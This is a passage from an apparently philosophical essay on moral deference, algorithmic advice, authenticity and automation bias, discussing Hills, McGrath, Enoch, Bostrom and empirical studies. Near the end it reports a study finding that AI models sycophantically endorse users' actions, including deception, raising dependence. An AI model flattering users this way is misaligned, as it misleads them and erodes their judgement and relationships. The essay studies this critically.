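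Some philosophers, including Raz, hold that certain values cannot be compared, so thinking harder may not close the gap. Their usual evidence is that a small improvement to one option can fail to settle a choice. Suppose the violinist is torn between a safer life and her music, and the hospital offers to shorten her stay by a day. If she had found the two options exactly equal, the shorter stay should make her choose surgery, yet she may well remain torn. If there is no correct comparison to discover, any number she gives is partly a decision about what sort of life to lead, and she might reasonably want to make that decision openly instead of in answer to a questionnaire.

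Independence faces a different challenge, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Imagine that someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

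Many people prefer A to B because A is certain to make them rich, but prefer D to C because both are unlikely to pay and D's prize is larger. No set of utilities fits both choices. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by the independence axiom they should not affect either choice. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

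The statistician Leonard Savage admitted that he first chose A and D. After setting out the options in a table like this one, he decided that his second choice was a mistake and changed it to C. For him, the theory was a tool of self-government because it exposed a conflict he was glad to resolve. But when the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented people with arguments for both sides in 1974, most of those who had chosen as Allais predicted did not change their minds. The philosopher Lara Buchak has since argued that it can be rational to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which would mean that such people need not be confused.

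This matters for the standard gamble, which always compares a certain outcome with a risky one. Someone who especially values certainty may give the certain outcome a very high score. If a program then applies that score to an operation whose result is uncertain, it will overstate how much she wants a recovery that isn't guaranteed. Djulbegovic and colleagues observe that people often violate expected utility theory, and suggest that this is one reason doctors' actual decisions differ from the thresholds the theory implies. A patient who endorses the independence axiom on reflection can treat her violations as mistakes, but if she rejects it, the procedure applies a rule about risk that she doesn't accept.

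### Values inside the estimate

Printing the 4 percent without the recommendation might be the simplest remedy, but the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that this would not remove values altogether. She thinks any algorithm people use for real decisions must contain them, even if its designers are perfectly disinterested.

One of Johnson's arguments is about inductive risk, the risk of drawing a false conclusion from limited evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that how sure someone needs to be before accepting a conclusion depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Johnson compares two uses of a program that recognises human shapes. If it switches on the lights in an office, 70 percent accuracy is tolerable, but if it stops a car from hitting pedestrians, it has to be almost perfect. To decide whether the program is accurate enough,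 its designers have to decide how much its mistakes matter.

The standard reply is that scientists, and by extension programs, should only state probabilities and leave others to act on them. Rudner anticipated this, arguing that to say a risk is 4 percent is also to accept a claim that might be wrong, so someone still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Defenders answer that having a degree of confidence in a claim isn't the same as accepting it. Johnson grants this for the sake of argument but points out that most programs go on to classify people. The reply therefore shows at most that the calculator's estimate is free of value judgments, not that its recommendation is.

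Johnson also argues that nobody can separate purely scientific standards, such as simplicity, from social ones. In 1992, American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien at the same dose for men and women. Twenty years later, it emerged that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many were unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson says that a preference for simplicity led researchers to treat men's bodies as the standard case. A critic could answer that the dose was wrong for women, so concern for accuracy would have been enough to correct it. The example shows that a simple model can contain hidden social assumptions, but it is weaker evidence that accuracy itself is a social value.

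The equation doctors use to estimate kidney function is a harder case for this critic. Until 2021, as Yu and colleagues explain, guidelines recommended adjusting it according to whether a patient was Black, because this brought the estimates closer to measured kidney function. Hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay Black patients' access to transplants and that it treated race as biology. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy against fairness. People openly disagreed about how much accuracy should count, and their disagreement affected the estimate itself, before anyone applied a threshold.

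Sometimes even defining "equally accurate" involves a choice. COMPAS is a program that American judges use to assess whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. This can happen even if a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose, for example, that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60 percent of those classed as high risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of those classed as low risk.

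| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Of those who don't reoffend, share classed as high risk | 20 of 60 (33 percent) | 10 of 70 (14 percent) |
| Of those who reoffend, share classed as low risk | 10 of 40 (25 percent) | 15 of 30 (50 percent) |

No program can make the scores mean the same thing in both groups and also give both groups the same false positive and false negative rates, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The developers have to decide which kind of fairness to give up.

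Defenders of the comparison with physics can reply that science involves value judgements too. Johnson would agree, since she takes her arguments from philosophers who first made them about science. A drug trial, for example, depends on judgements about which side effects to record and how much evidence is enough. So the presence of values can't by itself make it worse to trust an algorithm than to trust a theory. The difference is how much the user has left to decide. Whatever judgements physicists made in testing relativity, the sailor still chooses the harbour. A program's recommendation that the violinist have surgery already depends on some weighting of her music against her safety.

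### The hiring manager and her filter

In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, the philosopher Brett Karlan describes how a person can unknowingly carry out someone else's values. Following David Brink, he defines authenticity as acting on the ideals one sincerely and reflectively accepts at the time. Many theorists count authenticity as part of autonomy, but Karlan treats the two separately because someone can freely and rationally choose to go against one of her own values.

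His main example is Hallie, a hiring manager with more than 250 applications for one job. She wants to hire someone good and is committed to treating every applicant fairly. A filter program gives her 15 names, she interviews six people, and the one she hires does well. But if the filter rejected equally good applicants because of features unrelated to the job, her decision went against her own commitment to fairness.

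In one of Karlan's variations on the story, Hallie asks how the filter works and learns that it is a trade secret. In another, a human assistant sorts the applications, and Hallie notices that the applicants he selected mostly have white-sounding names and degrees from elite colleges. When she asks why, he says he wanted the "right kind of people", and she refuses to use his list. In the last version, Hallie doesn't care about fairness and approves of his choices. Karlan calls this decision authentic but sees nothing valuable in it, so he does not claim that authenticity is always good in itself.

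The contrast between the filter and the assistant is less clear than he suggests. The assistant was unusually candid, and many people who discriminate would give a respectable reason or not know their real one. If the company let outsiders test its filter, they could submit the same application a thousand times with different names, which would be hard to do with an assistant, so Hallie's problem in the second version is largely the secrecy.

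Karlan also makes authenticity depend on facts the decision-maker could not have known. He imagines a doctor, Dahlia, who has to treat an unconscious patient and can't reach the family. A program predicts that the patient would want aggressive treatment, so Dahlia goes ahead, but the patient later says she would have refused it. Karlan thinks Dahlia was blameless but her decision was inauthentic, because it conflicted with her commitment to respecting her patient's wishes.

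This seems to stretch the idea too far. Dahlia acted on her commitment and was unlucky, as she would have been if a relative had misremembered the patient's wishes. Hallie's case is different because her filter may apply a standard she would reject if she saw it. Similarly, a wrong estimate from the surgery calculator can lead the violinist to a bad result without making her decision any less her own, while a hidden threshold of 10 percent makes it less her own even if every estimate is correct.

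### What would bring the decision back in line

Karlan expects inauthentic decisions to be most likely when a complex choice depends partly on an opaque algorithm that its user knows little about. He considers three remedies and thinks people need all of them.

The first is to do without the algorithm. This makes sense when little depends on its help, or when a decision is too personal for it. For example, one of his characters, a graduate student thinking of leaving philosophy for law, would do better to talk to friends than to rely on a quick internet search. But he accepts that Hallie can't easily read 250 applications with care. If she skimmed them late at night, she might treat applicants less fairly than the filter did.

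The second is to use programs whose workings people can understand. Karlan rightly points out that an explanation helps authenticity only if it comes before the decision. He prefers models simple enough to read over complex ones explained by a second program, though he thinks simple models often perform much worse. Rudin disputes that they do. Even a readable model may not be enough. The violinist could follow every step of a points formula and still not notice that its cut-off was set as if a missed operation were nine times as bad as a needless one.

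Karlan's third remedy is second-order knowledge, or knowledge about algorithms in general and their effects. If Hallie had heard that some hiring filters do badly in fairness tests, she could have treated her list with more caution. Karlan admits that she still would not know whether her own filter was one of them.

The threshold rule suggests a more direct remedy for the surgery calculator. The program could show the patient the risk and the threshold, and let her change the threshold. Or it could ask how much worse she considers one mistake than the other and calculate the threshold from her answer. It would also need an option for patients who can't say. The doctor would have to explain what the numbers mean, and a patient who was frightened that morning might give an answer she later regretted. But she would at least know that the decision involved a judgement she could make herself.

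Hallie's commitment is harder to turn into a setting. If the company offered her a choice between a filter whose scores mean the same thing for every group and one that wrongly rejects good applicants at the same rate in every group, she would have to decide which she meant by "fair". She could leave that to the company, but then she would be deferring on a moral question, not just a technical one. She might also find that she had never decided, in which case neither a filter nor a careful assistant could have matched her values.

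## Is it worse to defer about right and wrong than about facts?

If Hallie lets a software company decide what counts as fair, philosophers would call this moral deference, which means adopting a moral judgement on another's word without seeing why it is right. Many find it stranger than other kinds of deference. When a chemist says that a powder is poisonous, a father can lock it away from his children without knowing any chemistry. But suppose the chemist also says that eating meat is wrong, and the father gives it up only because she said so. Even if she is right, it seems a shortcoming that he doesn't see why.

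In an interview with Pierson and Gibert in *Are there moral experts?*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath describes a man who knows the facts about factory farming and still thinks that eating meat is fine. His wife tells him it is immoral, so he becomes a vegetarian, and when people ask why, he says that his wife told him it was wrong. His answer seems odd, but it wouldn't if he were explaining that he turned left at a junction because she has a better sense of direction.

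People sometimes defer on a moral question because they lack relevant facts or have a special reason to distrust their own judgement. A history student may accept a lecturer's claim about which Nazi was the worst, but only because the lecturer knows more about what each of them did. Someone in a quarrel may ask a stranger who is being unfair, because her own stake makes her a poor judge. McGrath calls such cases impure. Deference is pure when a person has the same information as someone else and no special reason to distrust her own thinking, but accepts the other person's moral judgement because she considers it better than hers.

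A doctor's deference to a program can be pure or impure. Suppose two patients need the same operating theatre, and a program recommends operating on a mother of young children before a violinist. If the doctor agrees because the program has better estimates of how long each patient can safely wait, her deference is impure. If she already knows those estimates, and her only reason for believing that parents should come first is that the program ranks them first, her deference is pure.

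### What Hills thinks is missing

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) rejects the simplest explanation of why deferring about morality seems worse, that there is no moral knowledge to pass on. Anyone who believed that should stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people who refuse to defer usually think it important to make up their own minds. The difficulty of finding a reliable adviser doesn't explain this attitude either, because people have similar reasons to doubt themselves.

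Her own explanation is that deference leaves out moral understanding, a grasp of why something is right or wrong. She describes this as a set of abilities. People who understand why an act is wrong can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and identify the reasons for the conclusion, in this case and in similar ones. Suppose a nurse asks an ethics program whether she may discuss a patient's diagnosis with his brother, and the answer is no. She now knows what to do. If she also understands that the patient should decide who knows, she can work out that she shouldn't tell his employer either, and that she may talk to the brother if the patient asks her to.

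Such abilities take practice, so no one acquires them just by being told what is right. Ferreira said much the same about mere conformers, who extrapolate badly from guidance they don't understand. But Hills thinks deferring about right and wrong has another drawback. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the first one's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He isn't selfish, but he doesn't act for the reason that makes it right, which may be that the money belongs to the customer. His action is therefore right but not morally worthy. The sailor loses nothing comparable by relying on her satellite receiver, since she is just as safe in harbour as if she had worked out the clock correction herself.

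The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees with Hills about moral worth. A doctor's recommendation gives a patient a good reason to take a medicine, so a patient who takes it on that basis does the right thing for the right reason. Someone who acts on moral advice may be in the same position. Hills answers that this overlooks a difference: the adviser responds to the moral reasons, while the person advised responds only to the adviser. That difference is real, but it isn't clear that it should count against the person advised. A woman who loves her father but cannot tell whether she owes him the truth about his illness might follow a wise friend's advice. She seems to deserve credit for trying to treat him well.

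Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgement may do best to follow advice, just as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine might do better not to imitate a temperate person who has one. One example is Peter, whom the philosopher Karen Jones describes as committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who pointed it out to him. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, argues that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad. A person doesn't gain understanding by disregarding reliable advice, and she can still look for the reasons after accepting a verdict.

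### Two defences of moral deference

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that philosophers have chosen unrepresentative examples. In one of Sliwa's own, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and ask a friend whose judgement they trust whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer than Sara's, to pay more. They want to know whether this is fair, not whether Tom's parents would happily pay, which they may already know. Nobody would think worse of them for taking the friend's word.

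Sliwa gives two reasons why the friend might judge better. Tom and Sara would save money if the answer were yes, which could bias them. The friend may also be better at spotting unfairness, a skill Sliwa compares to reading X-rays, which doctors learn by looking at a great many. Someone who grew up with several siblings may have had more practice than an only child, and a person who asks for the more practiced person's opinion may gradually improve too.

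Sliwa explains the disturbing examples differently. In one, Sam sees a child drowning but doesn't want to ruin his new suit, so he rings a reliable friend to ask what he should do. The friend tells him to save the child, and he does. Sliwa thinks the trouble is that Sam had to ask, not that he believed the answer. In other cases, such as eating meat, the question is so controversial that it is hard to know whom to trust. And some people ask for moral advice because they want to avoid responsibility.

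Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, reply that controversy can't be the whole explanation, because it would also be odd to take someone's word that torturing babies is wrong, which nobody disputes. Sliwa can attribute that oddness to ignorance, as she does with Sam. A case like the wedding is a better test because it involves neither shocking ignorance nor public controversy, and deference does seem unobjectionable there.

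Davia and Palmira explain the oddity differently, suggesting that people who defer in the pure cases defer to an equal. McGrath similarly imagines two people looking out of the same window, one of whom asks the other what the weather is like. If this explanation is right, the oddity should disappear once someone has good evidence that the other person judges better.

McGrath doesn't think the oddity is an illusion. In the summary of her August 2026 talk, *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) explains it much as Hills does, arguing that someone who defers purely cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She defends this explanation against Sliwa and against Williamson's 2025 argument that unease about deference is a parochial preference for autonomy, which calls for therapy rather than a theory. She also thinks her account handles cases of artificial moral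 advisers better than authenticity-based accounts do.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, shifts the focus to the people whom a wrong decision would harm. He argues that everyone has a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, and that this duty sometimes requires people to defer. Suppose a manager has to decide in 100 cases whether it would be fair to dismiss someone. She would judge 80 cases correctly, and an older colleague 95. If she insists on relying on her own judgement, she will make 20 wrong decisions instead of 5. Her moral independence would harm 15 more employees, and she could hardly justify this to them by saying that her correct decisions had more moral worth.

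This seems to be a strong reply to anyone who would forbid moral deference. It is weaker when some errors are more serious than others, since the colleague's 5 mistakes might be far worse than the manager's 20. It also does not refute Hills's ideal, because the manager would do better still if she could learn to judge as well as her colleague.

Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about moral deference even when it is justified. He attributes this to the fact that moral judgements usually come with emotions directed at particular things. A good person cares about an animal's pain or a friend's humiliation, whereas someone who defers may care only about doing whatever turns out to be right. Enoch adds that people are generally uneasy about using opaque evidence to answer moral questions. If a lamp reliably turned red whenever its owner was about to do something wrong, living by the lamp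 would be as odd as living by another person's word. A learned model that classified actions as right or wrong without giving reasons would be much like the lamp.

### Checking a moral expert

Enoch's argument helps the manager only if she can find out that her colleague judges better. McGrath thinks finding this out is the real difficulty with moral experts. A weather app's user can check whether it is reliable by going outside and looking for rain, and people can judge a cobbler by his shoes without understanding how he made them. But the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard disagree about many moral questions, and anyone who wants to know which of them is right has to rely on her own moral judgement. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) quotes McGrath as saying that there is no "independent check" that is not itself seriously controversial.

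The people who most need a moral expert may be the worst at finding one, because someone with bad moral judgement will probably choose an adviser who shares it. By contrast, someone with no sense of direction can still tell which guide got her home.

Credentials don't solve the problem of identifying moral experts. Singer has suggested that moral experts reason well, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath objects that students who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Philosophy professors meet these criteria far better than the students do but still contradict one another.

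McGrath allows that there is some evidence to go on. If someone has often disagreed with a friend about moral questions and has usually come round to the friend's view, she has a reason to trust the friend next time. Unrest in a society may also be evidence that it is unjust. Sherman adds that people can sometimes identify a bad moral judge by the usual causes of error, such as bias or false information, even without a list of correct answers. McGrath has accepted, for example, that the abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' judgement. Sherman thinks this kind of evidence also helps in current controversies, including the one over same-sex marriage.

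These checks are harder to apply to a program. As with the surgery calculator's recommendations, no hospital record shows whether mothers should have had their operations first. Developers could test a program's moral verdicts against people's answers to the same questions, but a program that merely repeated common opinion would score very well, and one that had detected a widespread moral mistake would score lower for it. A user who often comes to agree with a program has only weak evidence that it judges well, because it may simply be persuasive. The program's maker also has financial interests, even if the program itself has none.

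An older blog post, Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, describes a practical substitute for a record. The writer deliberately leaves many moral questions to people who know more about them, and occasionally examines their reasoning to see whether he agrees. He doubts that this would work as well with a machine. A sensible person's mistakes tend to stay within limits, but a program that is right 99.99 percent of the time might still make bizarre ones. He mentions two pricing programs that responded to each other until a book about flies cost $23 million. An absurd moral verdict on an unfamiliar question might be much harder to recognise than an absurd price.

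### What morality would have to be

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, a reliable moral procedure resembles a scientific theory. It tracks facts that are independent of the person using it, and she can rely on it as a sailor using GPS relies on relativity. McGrath therefore presented the apparent strangeness of moral deference as a puzzle for realists. If there are moral facts to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and relying on those people should be no stranger than relying on geographers.

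Kantians, by contrast, hold that moral requirements are laws that a rational agent gives herself. She can test a principle by asking whether she could will that everyone act on it. She could not will that everyone break promises whenever it suited them, for example, because promises would then be worthless and she could not make one. If a program ran this test for her and she obeyed the result without thinking, her behaviour would conform to the moral law, but she would be following an external command instead of using her own reason to give herself the law.

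McGrath and her critics agree that this doesn't explain the oddity by itself, although it seems to. Kantians say that people can apply the test wrongly, so some are presumably better at it than others. Davia and Palmira argue that Korsgaard therefore faces the same puzzle as the realists, since she too thinks that the answers don't depend on who is asked.

But Kantians can accept that there are moral experts. A lawyer can tell a client exactly what a contract would commit her to, but he can't make her want to sign it. Similarly, a moral expert might work out which principles a person could will, but willing them would still be up to that person. On this view, a program could assist with moral reasoning and even correct it, but its accuracy would never be enough. Realists can say that blind deference is second-best because it lacks understanding, whereas Kantians can say that someone who defers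 blindly hasn't willed the principle herself, as morality requires.

Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes, such as plans or feelings, instead of describing facts. In the crudest version, "lying is wrong" means something like "boo to lying". Deferring to someone about morality would then be like cheering for a football team because a stranger does. McGrath points out that this view can't explain why most people find moral deference odd, because they don't think of moral claims as cheering and they argue about abortion as though there were a correct answer.

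Modern expressivists want to make sense of such arguments, so they cannot use the easy explanation either. Sliwa quotes one of them, Allan Gibbard, who says that when conditions are right, the fact that someone else finds a norm credible is a reason to accept it. On his view, deference can be reasonable even if there are no independent moral facts.

Expressivists could still say that moral conviction involves caring, and that nobody can acquire a concern just by accepting a statement. Gilbert Ryle used a similar idea to explain why people don't forget the difference between right and wrong. On his view, someone who stops caring about it has changed rather than lost information. McGrath once found this solution attractive, but she now thinks the belief usually comes before the concern. A man who realises he owes his sister more respect may start to feel and act differently as a result, and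 he could have learned it from someone else. Her reply is persuasive about people who do start to care, but an expressivist can say that those who never do have only learned which words to use.

So metaethics, the study of what morality is, affects what a person would lack if she deferred and whether a more accurate adviser could ever make up for it, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should defer.

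### Machines and uncertainty about what to do

Even a confident moral realist may be unsure what the moral facts are. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that this uncertainty undermines the main arguments both for and against replacing judges with machines. Defenders of human judges say that people are entitled to an explanation that matches how the decision was made, which opaque machines cannot give. Defenders of machines reply that people are entitled only to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

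Cox calls the uncertainty "normative" because it is about what one ought to do, and it can remain even when all the facts are known. A self-driving car might predict exactly whom it would hit if it turned, and its designers could still be unsure whether it should turn.

She argues that judges who respond rationally to such uncertainty will often fail to give the explanation that people demand of machines. Suppose a judge thinks a landlord is slightly more likely than not to be in the right, but that evicting his tenant would be a terrible injustice if he isn't. She might reasonably rule for the tenant to avoid the worse mistake, then write an opinion that defends only the tenant's legal argument. The opinion would not match how she decided, though she was neither biased nor dishonest about the facts.

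Cox objects to the other side that engineers usually have to set a machine's objective in advance, and they may not know what would make a decision better. She argues that they can't solve this by just picking an objective. One problem is dominance, the principle that a person should not choose an option if another is at least as good on every view they take seriously and better on at least one.

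Suppose a hospital is 60 percent confident that only the number of lives saved matters and 40 percent confident that fairness matters too. It builds only the first view into its program. Two waiting lists would save the same number of lives, but one is much fairer. The hospital should plainly choose the fairer list, yet the program scores both lists equally and might select either. A fixed objective also leaves out how serious a mistake could be. If the unfair list would save slightly more lives, the program would choose it, even if the hospital thought there was a 40 percent chance that doing so was a grave wrong.

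The hospital could build in both views and weight them 60 to 40, which would deal with these two examples. But its managers would also have to decide how much unfairness is as bad as one death, and they might be just as unsure about that. Cox claims only that hardwiring can prevent a machine from taking such uncertainty into account. The danger seems greatest when nobody can reopen the question after the program is in use.

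### Three designs for an artificial adviser

The most ambitious proposal is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it as the view that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than humans', so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. Bostrom uses the principle to argue that people should not write their own moral theory into such a system, because the theory is probably wrong. They should instead give the system a way of working out what they would want, or what is right. That would avoid the mistake Cox describes of fixing a doubtful objective in advance.

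For factual questions, the argument for deferring to a more intelligent system is the track-record argument on a larger scale. For moral questions, it also requires that there are moral truths for greater intelligence to discover, and that people can tell whether the system is reporting them honestly. If moral judgements depend on attitudes, a more intelligent system with different attitudes might not be a better guide. And if the system reported a shocking moral conclusion, people would have no independent record to help them decide whether it was an insight or a malfunction. They could ask for its reasons, but if they understood those reasons, they would no longer be deferring blindly.

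Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose a more modest adviser in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). It would gather the relevant facts and advise the user on how to act consistently with her own values. Someone who cares about animal welfare and workers' pay could ask it which eggs to buy. Most of this deference would be impure, since the program would provide information and consistency but the moral values would come from the user. It could help Peter, whose principles were sound but who applied them badly. But it would also help a user with bad principles act on them more effectively.

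Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that a user of such a program would still be too passive. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), they propose a program that mainly asks questions. It would ask the user to define her terms, give her reasons and face any contradictions, but leave the conclusion to her. This would give her practice in the abilities that Hills describes. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when it is cooperative and not merely deferential.

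Questions can steer people too. If the program's questions covered how worried the patient's brother must be but not what the patient wanted, they could lead the nurse to the wrong conclusion while she felt she was thinking for herself. Enoch's argument also applies here. If the program could reliably identify the right answer, a user who preferred to be questioned would expose other people to extra risk while she learned. That risk may be acceptable in a disagreement about eggs, but probably not in an emergency ward.

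### How far people accept moral advice from AI

Philosophers had long argued about whether moral deference seems wrong, but Andow (2019) noted in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?* that nobody had yet studied the intuition empirically. The experiments on AI advice are more recent, and AI models change quickly.

The best-known early experiment, now dated, is in Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). The researchers repeatedly asked the first version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers were sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, who went on to judge a dilemma of this kind. The answers shifted people's judgements towards the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 percent said they would have made the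 same judgement without it.

Later studies differ on whether people welcome such advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with replies from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025), which reports four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett found that people trusted artificial advisers less than human ones. Even those who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser more often in future than with a human one.

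The two results are compatible, because people can like a piece of advice and still dislike the idea of a machine adviser. But neither result shows whether the advice was good. The checking problem arises here too, because a high rating for "correct" means that the raters agreed with the advice or found it convincing.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than human respondents did, including when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, people who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering model more highly, trusted it more and were more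 willing to use it again. We would expect this from McGrath's argument, since people who can only check a moral adviser against their own judgement will tend to prefer one that agrees with them.

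## What happens to people's judgement when they rely on algorithms?

A doctor who follows the surgery calculator by habit is supposed to stop and think when something looks wrong. Experiments can test whether real doctors do this. Suppose the calculator advises that a patient can safely wait. If the advice is wrong and the doctor follows it although she could have noticed the mistake, psychologists call this automation bias. If the advice is right and she ignores it because she distrusts programs, they call it algorithm aversion. Years of following the calculator may also make her worse at assessing aneurysms by herself, which researchers call deskilling.

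### Following wrong advice

Accepting a program's wrong answer is not always bad reasoning. According to the track-record argument, a doctor may do best to adopt all of a reliable program's answers, including the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is bias only if she had the means to notice the error and didn't use them because of the program's advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. The clearest experiment on automation bias in the review is by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms the radiologists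 rated correctly.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The correct suggestions may have improved the results in the middle column, so the table does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of programs in clinical use. An inexperienced radiologist would rate about 62 percent of mammograms correctly at the experiment's error rate of 30 percent, and about 77 percent at an error rate of 5 percent, even if each wrong suggestion were just as likely to mislead her.

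A smaller study is better evidence of bias because it measured what people could do unaided. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers typically found 71 percent alone but only 39 percent with the AI. The researchers deliberately chose cases with many AI errors, so the size of the effect in an ordinary clinic could be quite different.

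Advice from people can mislead as much as advice from machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI.

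Patients can be better off overall with AI even when it causes automation bias in their doctors. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The radiologists presumably missed some cancers because of the program, but it helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

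Counting errors doesn't fully capture the effect on autonomy. A radiologist who sees a shadow, weighs it against the program's result and wrongly sides with the program has still used her judgement. But if she doesn't look properly because the program marked nothing, her deference isn't based on reasons. If autonomy requires responding to reasons, she has lost some of it, though only a little and only in her work.

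### Refusing good advice

The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. They found that people who had watched a formula make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. After seeing it make mistakes, they lost confidence in it more quickly than they would have in a person.

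Their later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), tested a remedy. Participants forecast how well students had done on a mathematics test, and earned more for accurate forecasts. When they had to use a model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, about a third chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, about three quarters chose it. In a further experiment, about as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only 2 points as when they could adjust them by 10. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model and the limits kept them close to it.

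Cheng and Chouldechova mostly confirmed this effect in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023), although they had some trouble reproducing the original results. Letting people choose which kind of algorithm to train also made them more willing to use the algorithm, but letting them choose its inputs did not.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, reported the opposite of aversion. Laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security experts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. These results may differ from those of the aversion studies because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may trust an algorithm too much until they see it make a mistake, and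 too little afterwards.

People who refuse an algorithm are not necessarily governing themselves, even if they look independent. A participant who wants the prize for accuracy but rejects the better forecast defeats her own purpose. (A patient who rejects the surgery calculator because she wants to make the decision herself is different, since accuracy isn't all she wants.) The result about small adjustments is more troubling. Being allowed to adjust the forecast by 2 points out of 100 gave people almost no control over it, yet it was enough to change their minds about using it. A hospital could make its doctors comfortable with a program by letting them make adjustments that hardly affect its output.

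### Doctors and programs together

If people sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes refuse good advice, having a person oversee a program will not necessarily combine the strengths of both. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and the combination did better in tasks that involved creating content.

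People who are more skilled than the program can often tell when to ignore it, but less skilled people usually can't. Their overrides therefore make decisions less accurate, for the reason shown in the track-record calculation.

In a trial that Sánchez discusses, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them consult GPT-4, a 2023 model considerably weaker than current ones. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent for their reasoning, compared with 74 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not measure either. GPT-4's higher score doesn't mean it should have replaced the physicians, because somebody had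 already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts.

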